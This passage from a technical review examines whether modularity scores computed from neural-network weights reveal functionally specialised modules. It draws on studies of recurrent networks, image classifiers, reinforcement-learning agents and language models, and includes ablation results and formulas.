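By all three measures, specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study with 100 neurons per module, reports the thresholds. A probing measure and a correlation measure began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. A third measure selected the 5% of weights that were best at reading one digit and counted how many lay in each module. It rose gradually from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman conclude that a network with a Q of 0.35 may have little or no specialisation.

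These networks would easily pass the earlier steps of the inference, but they fail the last one, from clusters to separate subtasks. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, a random graph as dense as the 25-neuron networks with $p=0.11$ could reach a Q of only about 0.12, whereas the networks themselves have a Q of 0.40. The partition is not in doubt either, because the researchers built the two modules themselves.

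The likely reason is that Q depends on the share of connections between modules, while information flow depends on how many there are. At a Q of 0.40, a module of 25 neurons still receives 69 connections from its neighbour, and a module of 100 receives 1,100. Picking out one digit from ten takes about 3.3 bits, not much more than the single bit the task requires, and the signals have several time steps to cross. Training doesn't reward a module for ignoring the other digit. Béna and Goodman did find that the number of cross-connections was the main influence on specialisation when each module saw only its own digit.

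If that holds at larger sizes, wider networks should need scores even closer to the maximum. Two modules of 1,000 neurons with $p=0.01$ have the same Q of 0.49 as the 25-neuron modules, but 10,000 connections between them in each direction. Q also makes the rise look more sudden than it is, because it barely changes when communication between modules drops sharply. Cutting the connections between 25-neuron modules from six to one raises Q only from 0.490 to 0.498.

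Ordinary trained networks are far from this range. About 10% of a module's connections lead outside it at $p=0.11$, and about 1% at $p=0.01$. In the pruned classifiers that Filan and colleagues divided into four clusters, between 43% and 52% of an average cluster's edge weight connected it to other clusters. The networks are too different for the thresholds to carry over exactly, but the thresholds give no reason to expect specialisation at such modest scores.

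The networks with the most specialised modules were poor at the task. Béna and Goodman report an accuracy of about 60% with a single connection each way. A network that read both digits perfectly but whose modules exchanged no information would be right about 55% of the time, since the digits match in a tenth of cases and a guess between them would be right in half of the rest. The modules in these networks are specialised partly because they can barely communicate. As connections were added, accuracy improved and specialisation declined.

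### What the three measures may miss

A probe can read information that a network never uses. Béna and Goodman ran into this problem in the first version of their study, where a new readout trained on a module's full state did very well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained. For the probing measure, they therefore put a five-neuron bottleneck between each module and its output.

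Saha and colleagues give a clear example of the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They trained ten recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. A standard regression method found one direction in activation space that tracked the motion evidence and another that tracked the colour evidence, with $R^2$ values of 0.77 and 0.76. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

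A module in Béna and Goodman's networks could likewise contain readable information about the other digit without using it, and would then count as less specialised than it is. Their ablation measure does not rule this out, because it tests a new classifier trained to read digits, not the network's own answers. Their weight-selection measure does not rule it out either, because it also selects weights for reading a digit. A better test would be to remove a module's information about the other digit and check whether the network still solves the original task.

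The measures also miss a division of labour between the modules. In the main version of the task, each module outputs an answer and the network uses the more confident one. Béna and Goodman found that networks relied more on a single module to decide as the number of cross-connections increased. That module needs both digits, so it looks unspecialised, while the other mostly supplies context. Béna and Goodman accept that this could count as a form of specialisation.

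The structural measure also has a weakness. The formula for Q gives every connection a weight of one, whereas a weight graph uses the actual sizes of the weights. If the connections between modules were three times as strong as those inside, a network with $p=0.11$ would have a Q of 0.25 instead of 0.40. Training might well strengthen the few connections between modules if they have to carry a lot of information, so some of these networks may be less modular than the formula implies.

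Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity and that they did not systematically try others. They also accept that networks this small and simple may be unable to develop the specialisation found in bigger ones. Their result is strongest as a counterexample, since a high score did not guarantee specialised modules even in a setting designed to favour them.

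### Specialisation without a change in Q

Several factors that do not appear in the formula for Q had a large effect on specialisation, including whether the subtasks were really separate. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialisation fell, because each digit then provided a good deal of information about the other. When they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module its own set of letters, specialisation rose.

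Limiting the number of neurons had the most effect when both modules received both digits. Specialisation was lower overall in these networks, but it increased once the modules were too small for either to handle both digits alone. It also increased with a narrow bottleneck before the output, and with a shared output layer instead of two modules competing to produce the output.

Specialisation could also change while a network was running. Béna and Goodman measured it at each time step in networks whose modules had separate inputs and a shared output. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provide new information at every step, specialisation kept falling. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialised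 in it. Once the second appeared, each module specialised in its own digit, and then specialisation dropped again.

The weights stay fixed throughout a run, so the network has one weight graph and one Q for all these stages. A statement about what a cluster does may therefore be true at one step and false two steps later, and an ablation that lasts for the whole run combines the cluster's effects from every stage.

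### Separate activity with unseparated weights

The opposite mismatch occurs when groups of neurons behave independently but the weights barely show it. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) split the neurons of recurrent networks into two fixed halves and, during training, penalised the estimated mutual information between them, meaning how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. They did not specify what either half should do.

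They tried two tasks. In one, the network had to remember two bits, which separate input pulses switched on and off. In the other, it received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to recover both. They then computed Q for the two halves, once from the correlations between the neurons' activations and once from the sizes of the recurrent weights.

| Task | Penalty on large weights | Q from activity | Q from weights |
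|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | Yes | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Signal separation | Yes | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation | No | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Without a penalty on large weights (the last row), the halves were as separate in their activity as before, but the weight graph showed almost no trace of the division. A search for the partition with the highest Q would probably not have found the two halves. This may be because nothing shrinks the unneeded weights, so they remain in the graph and obscure the ones that matter.

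The halves tended to take on different jobs. Tomoda and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how much more each half's activity correlated with one output than with the other. The average was 0.46 for signal separation without the weight penalty. Scores varied a lot between runs, partly because some networks divided the six output variables in a way that did not match the two signals. For the memory task, the average was 0.62, compared with 0.07 for networks trained without the mutual information penalty, which did the task just as well. Training on a task with two independent parts was therefore not enough to make each half handle one part, although those networks could have divided their neurons in some other way.

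This is weaker evidence than ablating the halves would provide, which the researchers did not do. Training directly rewarded independent activity, so a high Q from activity is close to what they trained for. Two groups can also share no information because one of them is doing nothing. In ten of the 20 memory networks, Q from weights stayed below 0.1, and in the example that Tomoda and colleagues show from this group, one half performed nearly all of the task while the other produced little but noise.

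Activity also separated earlier than the weights did. In the ten memory networks that developed clear structure, Q from activity rose within the first 300 training steps, while Q from weights climbed more slowly. The order was the same in the signal networks. A low modularity score from weights partway through training is therefore poor evidence that a network's activity has not yet divided.

### Functions that no group of neurons contains

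In Tomoda and colleagues' networks, the separate parts were at least groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues found separate functions in networks where the parts were not groups of neurons at all. They scored each division with the double dissociation index,

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(\min(s_1,s_2)-\max(c_1,c_2),\,0\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the drop in accuracy on task $i$ when they ablate its own part, and $c_i$ is the drop on task $i$ when they ablate the other task's part. The index subtracts the larger of the two unwanted drops from the smaller of the two wanted ones, so one clean result cannot make up for a messy one.

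Their networks for judging motion and colour provide an example. The table gives average accuracies across the ten networks.

| Part ablated | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two parts | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The wanted drops average 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unwanted ones 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. Guessing is right half the time, so accuracy could fall by only 37 points, and the index is about three quarters of its maximum of 0.37. The last row shows that the division is incomplete, because both tasks also relied on activity outside the two parts.

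To find the parts, Saha and colleagues multiply the activations $h$ of all the neurons by a matrix $T$, giving new coordinates $z=Th$. They assign some coordinates to each task and leave the others as a remainder. To ablate a part, they set its coordinates to zero at every time step and convert the result back into activations. What counts as a part depends on what $T$ may do:

1. At the unit level, $T$ can only reorder the neurons, so each part is a group of whole neurons.
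2. At the orthogonal level, $T$ can rotate the activation space, so a part can be a set of directions that each involve many neurons. Directions in different parts are perpendicular.
3. At the linear level, $T$ can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit, and the directions need not be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it, and two neurons are enough to show how they differ. Suppose the neurons have activations $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=a-b$, where signal $a$ matters only to one task and signal $b$ only to another. Ablating either neuron damages both tasks, because the remaining neuron mixes the signals. But $h_1+h_2=2a$ and $h_1-h_2=2b$, so rotating the axes separates the tasks perfectly. If the activations were instead $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=b$, the combinations that recover the signals would be $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$, which are not perpendicular, so only the linear level would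 separate the tasks cleanly.

For the two tasks with nothing in common, responding opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two, the index came out as follows:

| Level | tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Orthogonal | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A bad choice of neurons does not fully explain the zero for tanh. The unit-level parts came from ranking the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task, but when Saha and colleagues trained a search for better groups, the index still reached only 0.08. In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, rotation failed too, and only the linear level revealed a separation. The linear level includes every rotation, so its best possible score cannot be lower than the orthogonal one, and the slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in softplus networks must come from the search.

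### What a graph of neurons would show

Saha and colleagues did not build weight graphs, so the following point about modularity scores is an inference. We can extend the first two-neuron example with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two outputs, $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$. Ignoring signs, all eight connections have a strength of 1. If one cluster contains $a$, its output and one neuron, and the other contains $b$, its output and the other neuron, then half the edge strength lies inside clusters. This is exactly the share expected by chance, so Q is 0 even though the two functions do not interfere at all.

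We could redraw this graph in the rotated coordinates, where it would become two separate chains with a Q of 0.5. But choosing the rotation requires knowing which signals matter to which task, and weight graphs were attractive because they did not need that information. In most networks, the redrawn graph would also be incomplete, because the activation function applies to each neuron separately and so makes the rotated coordinates interact in ways that the edges do not represent.

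Saha and colleagues grouped neurons by their activity and did not score the weights, so it is still unknown whether a high Q would have picked out the softplus networks. This would be fairly easy to test. The softplus and tanh networks have the same size and learn the same tasks, but only the softplus networks keep the two tasks in separate neurons. If Q on the weights, compared with a shuffle baseline, did not distinguish the two kinds of network, it would be hard to see how the score could be evidence about function.

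### Whether the map creates the separation

Because a linear map is flexible and Saha and colleagues train it on the correct answers for each task, it might produce a separation that the network does not have. They checked this on the ten motion and colour networks.

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |

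The random maps show that stretching and skewing are not enough, but nobody would expect a random direction to match a task. Shuffled answers are a better control because the map goes through the same training but has nothing real to learn.

A harder test uses real tasks that share a computation, which the method should not separate. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, and with one that adds a cue about which stimuli to compare. They tried many part sizes and limits on stretching and kept the best result for each pair. The index never rose above 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks, so the method correctly failed to separate the tasks.

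The scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for the unrelated tasks are also the best over these settings, so they are somewhat inflated. During training, the researchers saved whichever version of the map did best on a rough proxy for the index, which also tends to raise the scores. Neither choice can explain the gap between the pairs, because the researchers searched the same settings for the overlapping tasks and used new trials for the final test in every case.

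The controls don't establish that the parts perform separate computations for each task. Each network receives a signal that identifies the current task. The directions assigned to a task must carry enough information to produce its answers, but they may also carry this signal. Removing the signal could ruin one task and leave the other intact even if the two shared most of their machinery. Similarly, removing a transistor can stop one video game from running even if the transistor wasn't made for that game. Ablating only the task signal and comparing the damage with that from the original ablation would help show whether losing the signal accounts for it.

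### Images and language

The results for larger models rest on retrieval tests rather than ablation. Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. To test a part, they took an image or sentence, found its nearest neighbours using only that part of the activations, and checked what the neighbours had in common with the original.

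In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style part shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content part did. Neighbours in the content part shared the image's content about five times as often as those in the style part did. When the parts had to be groups of whole neurons, both ratios were close to 1. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed the same pattern for syntax and meaning. ResNets were an exception. ResNet-50's ratios were only about 1.2, even at the linear level.

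Retrieval shows how a model arranges information, but not what the model would lose if that information were removed. The regression directions for motion and colour also carried much information, yet removing them had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content part to see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. Until that experiment is done, the only causal evidence for separate functions outside groups of neurons comes from small recurrent networks.

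### Grouping neurons by inputs or by effects

Even when functions do belong to groups of neurons, the right groups may depend on whether a neuron's function is what drives it or what it affects. Lange and colleagues found, as described earlier, that these two ways of grouping neurons gave very different clusters in small MNIST networks. Since many partitions can have nearly the same Q, the disagreement might have been an accident of the search. To check, they scored the clusters from one measure on the similarity graph of the other:

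$$\frac{Q(A,P_B)+Q(B,P_A)}{2}$$

The graphs $A$ and $B$ come from two similarity measures, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the best partitions found for each. If both partitions belonged to the same set of partitions with nearly equal modularity scores, each would still score well on the other's graph. The results confirmed the original pattern, so these near-ties do not seem to explain it.

The split also persisted in wider and deeper networks. Training made the two kinds of grouping slightly more similar, but they still differed greatly. In the deeper networks, dropout raised Q most in the early layers when Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by inputs, and most in the later layers when they grouped them by effects.

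All these networks learned to recognise digits, a task that Lange and colleagues say may not have a meaningful modular solution. They think the two kinds of grouping might agree better in larger models trained on more structured tasks. They also stress that Q is only a proxy for modular design.

The distinction may help explain the uneven results of Hod and colleagues. Their clusters often did well on feature visualisation, which depends on what activates a group of neurons, but ablating them, which measures their effects, seldom harmed particular classes. An undirected weight graph does not distinguish what activates neurons from what they affect, so a cluster could group neurons that respond to similar things but affect many classes. A researcher who tested only what activates such a cluster, or only its effects, would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

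## Networks trained to have modular connections

Training that rewards separation can raise modularity scores far above those of ordinary networks. Researchers can then check whether the functions separate too, and the results so far are mixed. One penalty separated the clusters almost perfectly but did not make them more specialised. Another penalty produced game-playing networks with separate modules for moving along different axes.

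### Penalising eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor clusters to the training error. They penalised the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering, because the n-cut itself depends on a partition, and partitions change in jumps, which makes it hard to use as a penalty. The Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero for every disconnected piece of the graph, and small eigenvalues mean that the graph is nearly disconnected. In the two triangles joined by one edge, the second eigenvalue is 0.205. Weakening the joining edge from 1 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.031.

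Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so training can lower them step by step. For the symmetric form of the Laplacian, $L_{\text{sym}}$, the slope is simple:

$$\frac{\partial\lambda_i}{\partial L_{\text{sym}}}=u_iu_i^{\top}$$

where $u_i$ is the eigenvector, scaled to length 1, that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$.

Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks, with n-cuts for 12 clusters.

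| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled copies | Beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In pruned networks, the penalty increased clusterability relative to the shuffled copies but reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. In unpruned networks, it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more than that of the trained networks, so the new mix of weight sizes was enough to explain the lower n-cut. Filan and colleagues describe the penalised networks as more clusterable relative to their copies, but that is true only of the pruned networks.

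### A clustered start

Their other method changes only the starting weights. They give each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiply weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.

In pruned MNIST networks with four layers of 256 neurons, this method lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while the shuffled copies stayed at about 9.2. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% without the method. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut fell from 8.69 to 6.27, again with almost no loss of accuracy. The convolutional networks used a milder version, with factors of 0.8 and 2.8, and after pruning none of them had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

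These gaps are much larger than those ordinary training produces, but they are weak evidence about function. The tags were random, so the task had no influence on which neurons started in the same group. An untrained network with these starting weights would probably also be more modular than its shuffled copies. Training might have given the groups separate functions or just left them in place, and Filan and colleagues did not test which.

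### Why an optimised score is weaker evidence

Training a network to have a high modularity score makes the score weaker evidence about function. Gradient descent lowers the training penalty through whichever changes reduce accuracy least, and some of those changes have nothing to do with how functions are divided among the network's parts.

Rescaling ReLU neurons is one such change, which Filan and colleagues blocked with the normalisation described earlier. But normalisation does not prevent training from cutting off trivial groups. Suppose three corner pixels that are always black each connect only to their own hidden neuron, and those three neurons have no other connections. The graph then has at least four disconnected pieces, so its first four eigenvalues are zero and so is the penalty. The rest of the network, which includes 189 of the 192 hidden neurons, may be no more modular than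 before.

Disconnected groups might explain part of the improvement in the table, because each one takes up one of the 12 clusters and adds nothing to the n-cut. In the larger pruned MNIST networks, using 10 clusters instead of 12 lowers the n-cut by about 1.7, so two disconnected groups could account for a fall from 7.11 to 5.51. Such groups also seem to have caused the near-zero n-cuts that led Filan and colleagues to retrain some networks. For the eigenvalue penalty, they report average n-cuts but not cluster sizes, which would show whether disconnected groups contributed to the improvement.

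### Near-perfect clusters without specialisation

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* uses a simpler measure, which applies to one weight matrix at a time:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ equal clusters, the score expected by chance is $1/k$. The researchers first looked for clusters in ordinary networks, grouping neurons either by their weights or by the similarity of the gradients their weights received during training. Grouping by gradients worked slightly better, but in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score with even two clusters was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They call such clusters "highly enmeshed".

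They then trained networks to increase $C$. They did not search for clusters this time, but cut each layer into equal blocks of neurons in advance. The scores rose dramatically, as in Pythia-70m, a small language model:

| Clusters | Chance | Ordinary model | After two epochs with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

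To test a cluster's function, they ran the network with only that cluster switched on, and with only that cluster switched off. In a CIFAR-10 network trained for clusters, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But the blocks of an ordinary network specialised in particular classes to a similar degree. When the language model Gemma was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, its clusters did not specialise with or without the penalty, and the penalty reduced accuracy. The results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same counts.

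A small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 shows even more clearly that the penalty can raise the score without any apparent change in method. The penalty made every component completely clusterable, but the model still solved the task, and its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs) had the same mathematical pattern as an ordinary model's. The researchers conclude that it had learned the same algorithm.

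This is probably because the penalty separates neurons only within a single matrix. The layers before and after it can still mix everything, so each cluster can receive information about the whole input and contribute to every output. The researchers say their approach could extend to modules several layers deep if the clusters of successive matrices matched.

$C$ is also easier to inflate than Q. If two hidden ReLU neurons both feed two neurons in the next hidden layer with four weights of 1, and each cluster contains one neuron from each layer, $C$ is 0.5. Rescaling can change the four weights to 100, 1, 1 and 0.01 without changing what the network computes, and this raises $C$ to 0.9998. Q stays at 0 for these four edges because it subtracts the within-cluster weight expected from the neurons' degrees.

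### Smaller circuits

The penalty did make the circuits for individual CIFAR-10 classes smaller. The researchers found each circuit by repeatedly deleting connections that the network did not need for that class. The circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Rescaling cannot explain this difference, because deleting a connection does the same damage before and after rescaling.

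They also argue that the penalty could not have produced the difference just by removing weights, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different clusters. That number looks too low, since a 64 × 64 weight layer with four equal clusters has 1,024 weights within clusters and 3,072 between them. Even so, 3,072 weights are only 1.1% of the network's parameters.

A few missing weights can make many others unnecessary, however. Each neuron that feeds the clustered layer has 4,096 incoming weights. If a class needs only one of the four clusters, 48 of the 64 neurons become unnecessary for it, along with nearly 200,000 weights. The circuits could therefore shrink simply because each class reaches the output through fewer clusters. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they are not evidence of separate functions, because two classes might both rely on the same small set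 of weights. The study measured the size of the circuits but not how much they overlap.

### Modules for moving in different directions

The best evidence that function can follow structure comes from Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle's *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025). They trained agents in small grid worlds using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In one task, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In another, it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a third task adds a vertical dimension to the obstacles. The network receives the positions of objects relative to the agent and chooses a direction to move. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is also the success rate.

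The penalty makes long connections expensive. Each neuron has a position in a drawing of the network, with one row per layer, and the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum\log\big((d_{ij}-0.95)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons. This runs from 1, for neurons directly above each other, to about 1.41, for neurons at opposite ends of their rows. A small weight on the longest connection costs about nine times as much as on the shortest. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two half its size, which favours sparse networks. Every so often, the algorithm also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer if that lowers the total cost.

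Soligo and colleagues built on earlier locality penalties. They credit Liu, Gan and Tegmark with using such a penalty to make drawings of networks easier to read, and Achterberg and colleagues with placing a recurrent network in space to study links with the brain.

After training with the penalty, they removed the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty. To find modules, they started with the Louvain algorithm, which on its own tended to split modules by depth. They therefore ran it without the inputs, attached each input to the cluster it was most strongly connected to, and then merged adjacent clusters as long as this raised the sum of two scores. The first was isolation, the share of a module's edge weight that stays inside it. The second was agreement with clusters based on correlated activations, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical partitions.

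At the strongest penalty in the main experiments, isolation averaged 0.95 and agreement 0.83. The agreement score is inflated because the merging step selected partitions partly for their agreement. Plain Louvain clusters from the same networks reached an agreement of only 0.38.

The interventions are more informative. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its weights with −50, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. These are the results for two networks trained on the key task:

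| Penalty $\lambda$ | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | None | 51.0% | 49.0% | 94% |
| 0.12 | First | 2.4% | 97.6% | 35% |
| 0.12 | Second | 97.1% | 3.0% | 39% |
| 0.02 | None | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99% |
| 0.02 | First | 4.8% | 95.2% | 40% |
| 0.02 | Second | 72.0% | 28.0% | 16% |

With the stronger penalty, disabling the modules produced a clean double dissociation. With the weaker penalty, disabling the second module reduced left and right moves by less than half, so the functions were less separate when the connections were less separate. In a network for the three-dimensional task, disabling each of three modules reduced moves along that module's axis to about 6% of all moves.

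Reversing the signs of a module's weights did more harm than disabling it. In the first network, the reversal reduced the success rate to 14% for one module and 8% for the other, because the agent moved the wrong way along that axis.

Both interventions also change the weights that lead directly into the movement outputs, and changing only those weights might have had a similar effect. A stricter test would ablate only the module's hidden neurons. Another useful check would be whether an agent that can no longer move up or down still lines up with the correct column. Soligo and colleagues report that in the obstacle tasks, a smaller share of the remaining moves ended in failure, but that could partly be because the agent wandered for longer.

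### Checks on the locality penalty

Three other results make it less likely that the modules are an artefact of the penalty. The same method produced only one module in agents that played Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis. In the key task, at every penalty strength, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, because both need it. Further training without the penalty after pruning did not make the modules less isolated, although the deleted connections could not grow back.

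The locality penalty can still fail. If the constant 0.95 in the formula is changed to 1, connections between neurons directly above each other are no longer penalized. Many of these connections then remain after training, and isolation is high. Anyone who looked only at isolation would have preferred this version, but its agreement with the activation clusters never exceeds 0.3 and does not rise steadily with the penalty. Trivial separation also occurred in some networks for the key task, where one of the four movement outputs lost all its connections.

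Modularity reduced performance somewhat. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success fell by 11.4% in the obstacle task ($\lambda\approx0.02$), 12.5% in its three-dimensional version ($\lambda\approx0.04$) and 0.8% in the key task ($\lambda\approx0.02$). As the penalty grew, the networks for the obstacle tasks responded less to the obstacles and eventually only to the goal. Performance collapsed once $\lambda$ passed a threshold above the main experiments' range, which ended at about 0.15. In Pong, some agents were already much worse just above 0.05.

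### Noise that favours separate paths

Other penalties contain no clusters, distances or scores, so any clusters that appear are better evidence that the network decomposes into functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. The researchers added noise to each neuron's activation $h$, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. The trained networks mixed the four inputs when the variance was the same for all neurons ($\alpha=0$), but their weights divided into four groups when it grew with activity ($\alpha=1$ or 2).

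For small noise, the extra error is roughly what the following penalty adds:

$$L_{WA}=\sum_\ell\sum_{i,j}\big(W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big)^2\,\big|h^{(\ell)}_j\big|^{\alpha}$$

where $h^{(\ell)}_j$ is the activation of the neuron that the weight leads out of. Training with this penalty instead of noise gave the same four groups. With $\alpha=0$, it becomes the ordinary L2 penalty on squared weights. That penalty does not change if we rotate the activations and the weights with them, so mixing the signals costs nothing, and in these experiments it did not produce modules.

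The activation function also mattered, with clear modules under a version of ReLU but much weaker ones under tanh. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found separate functions in their tanh networks only along directions that combined many neurons.

Dropout produced modules in this task too. It sets an activation $h$ to zero with probability $p$, which is the same as adding noise with an average square of $ph^2$. This noise is another possible explanation, besides redundancy, for why dropout made the image classifiers of Filan and colleagues more clusterable.

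The most convincing check was to change the task while keeping the penalty the same, and the structure changed with the task. When two of the inputs had to be combined before the functions were applied, the first layer of weights had three groups and the later layers had four. When two of the results had to be combined at the end, the first three layers had four groups and the mixing took place in the last layer.

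The study did not ablate the groups. But if four groups have no connections between them from input to output, ablation can add little, because a group cannot affect an output it has no path to.

Modules formed only with enough data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that differ in that input but are similar in all the others. If each input's range has to be divided into ten intervals, four inputs give 10,000 combinations and eight give 100 million. Real tasks with many parts may therefore need far too much data for modules to form this way.

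### Sparsity and task-selective weights

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) reward only small or absent weights. Their networks have three hidden layers of 300 neurons and apply five rules to the same pair of binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule has its own outputs.

Shi and colleagues switched off one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in every matrix with the largest effects, excluding those with almost none. With only these weights, the network could still apply that rule fairly well but did worse on the others. An L1 penalty made the sets much smaller and more specific. They also scored how far each weight's importance was concentrated on a single rule, with a maximum score of 1. In the last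 of the three hidden-layer matrices, the score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. It stayed low in the first matrix, where the rules continued to share weights. An L2 penalty worked less well.

They also recombined the parts to compute $a(a+b)$ without further training, by feeding the output of the weights for $a+b$, together with $a$, into the weights for multiplication. With strong penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule. This is good evidence that a part can perform its function alone, though the researchers had to convert the intermediate result back into a valid input themselves.

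The rules are less completely separated than this may suggest. Shi and colleagues count correct bits, so a network that has lost a rule can still get many of its bits right by chance. In a related experiment that gave one rule extra weight in training, a rule's own set was, relative to the full network, at most about 16 to 19 percentage points more accurate on that rule than on the others.

Their concentration score, which they call modularity, is not Q and is not computed from a graph. The sets consist of individual weights and can overlap, so one neuron may have weights in several of them. It is not known whether community detection would find these parts. The L1 penalty would probably raise Q anyway, because sparse graphs score higher by chance.

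### What the successful cases share

The navigation and noise experiments produced networks that were almost completely separate from input to output. Complete separation guarantees some independence of function, but even a slight connection between modules removes that guarantee. In Béna and Goodman's networks, for example, modules could still share most of their information at a Q of 0.40. A penalty on single matrices can bring $C$ to 0.97 and still leave many routes between clusters through the other layers.

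The successful cases also used tasks with parts that a person can list in advance, such as axes of movement, unrelated functions or arithmetic rules. Recognising digits or photographs has no such obvious division. None of the successful studies relied on the modularity score alone. Soligo and colleagues changed the modules' weights, Shi and colleagues ran and recombined the parts, and the noise study altered the task to see whether the structure would change too.

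The penalties and the tasks both differ, so it is not clear which matters more. Applying the penalty from *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* to every layer of a navigation network, with matching clusters, would help separate their effects. If the clusters then handled different axes, the earlier failure was probably due to the task or to penalising single matrices. Otherwise, rewarding a high score would seem a poor way to get separate functions, even when the task has them.

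## Clusters found in language models

Since 2025, researchers have also run community detection on language models with up to eight billion parameters, far larger than most of the networks discussed so far. Some of the clusters they found pass demanding ablation tests, and the evidence that those clusters have functions comes from these tests rather than from a modularity score. In the study that reports Q for its clusters, the score is about what a random graph of the same size would reach.

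### A map of GPT-2's attention heads

A transformer has no obvious weight graph, because its parts connect only through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gets round this by using attention heads as nodes and comparing what one head writes to the stream with what a later head reads from it. If $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $R$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, their coupling is

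$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the stream leaves it unchanged, and so does multiplying either matrix by a constant, so it avoids two of the problems that affect ordinary weight graphs.

A head reads from the stream in three ways: to compute what to match, to compute which tokens match it, and to collect the information it will move. Each pair of heads in different layers therefore has three couplings. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads in 12 layers, which gives 28,512 couplings. Wang kept the 1,051 that were exceptionally strong compared with couplings of the same kind between heads the same number of layers apart. Two heads share an edge if Wang kept at least one of their couplings, and the edge's strength is the number kept. Eleven heads have no edges, and the other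 133 form a single connected graph with 717 edges.

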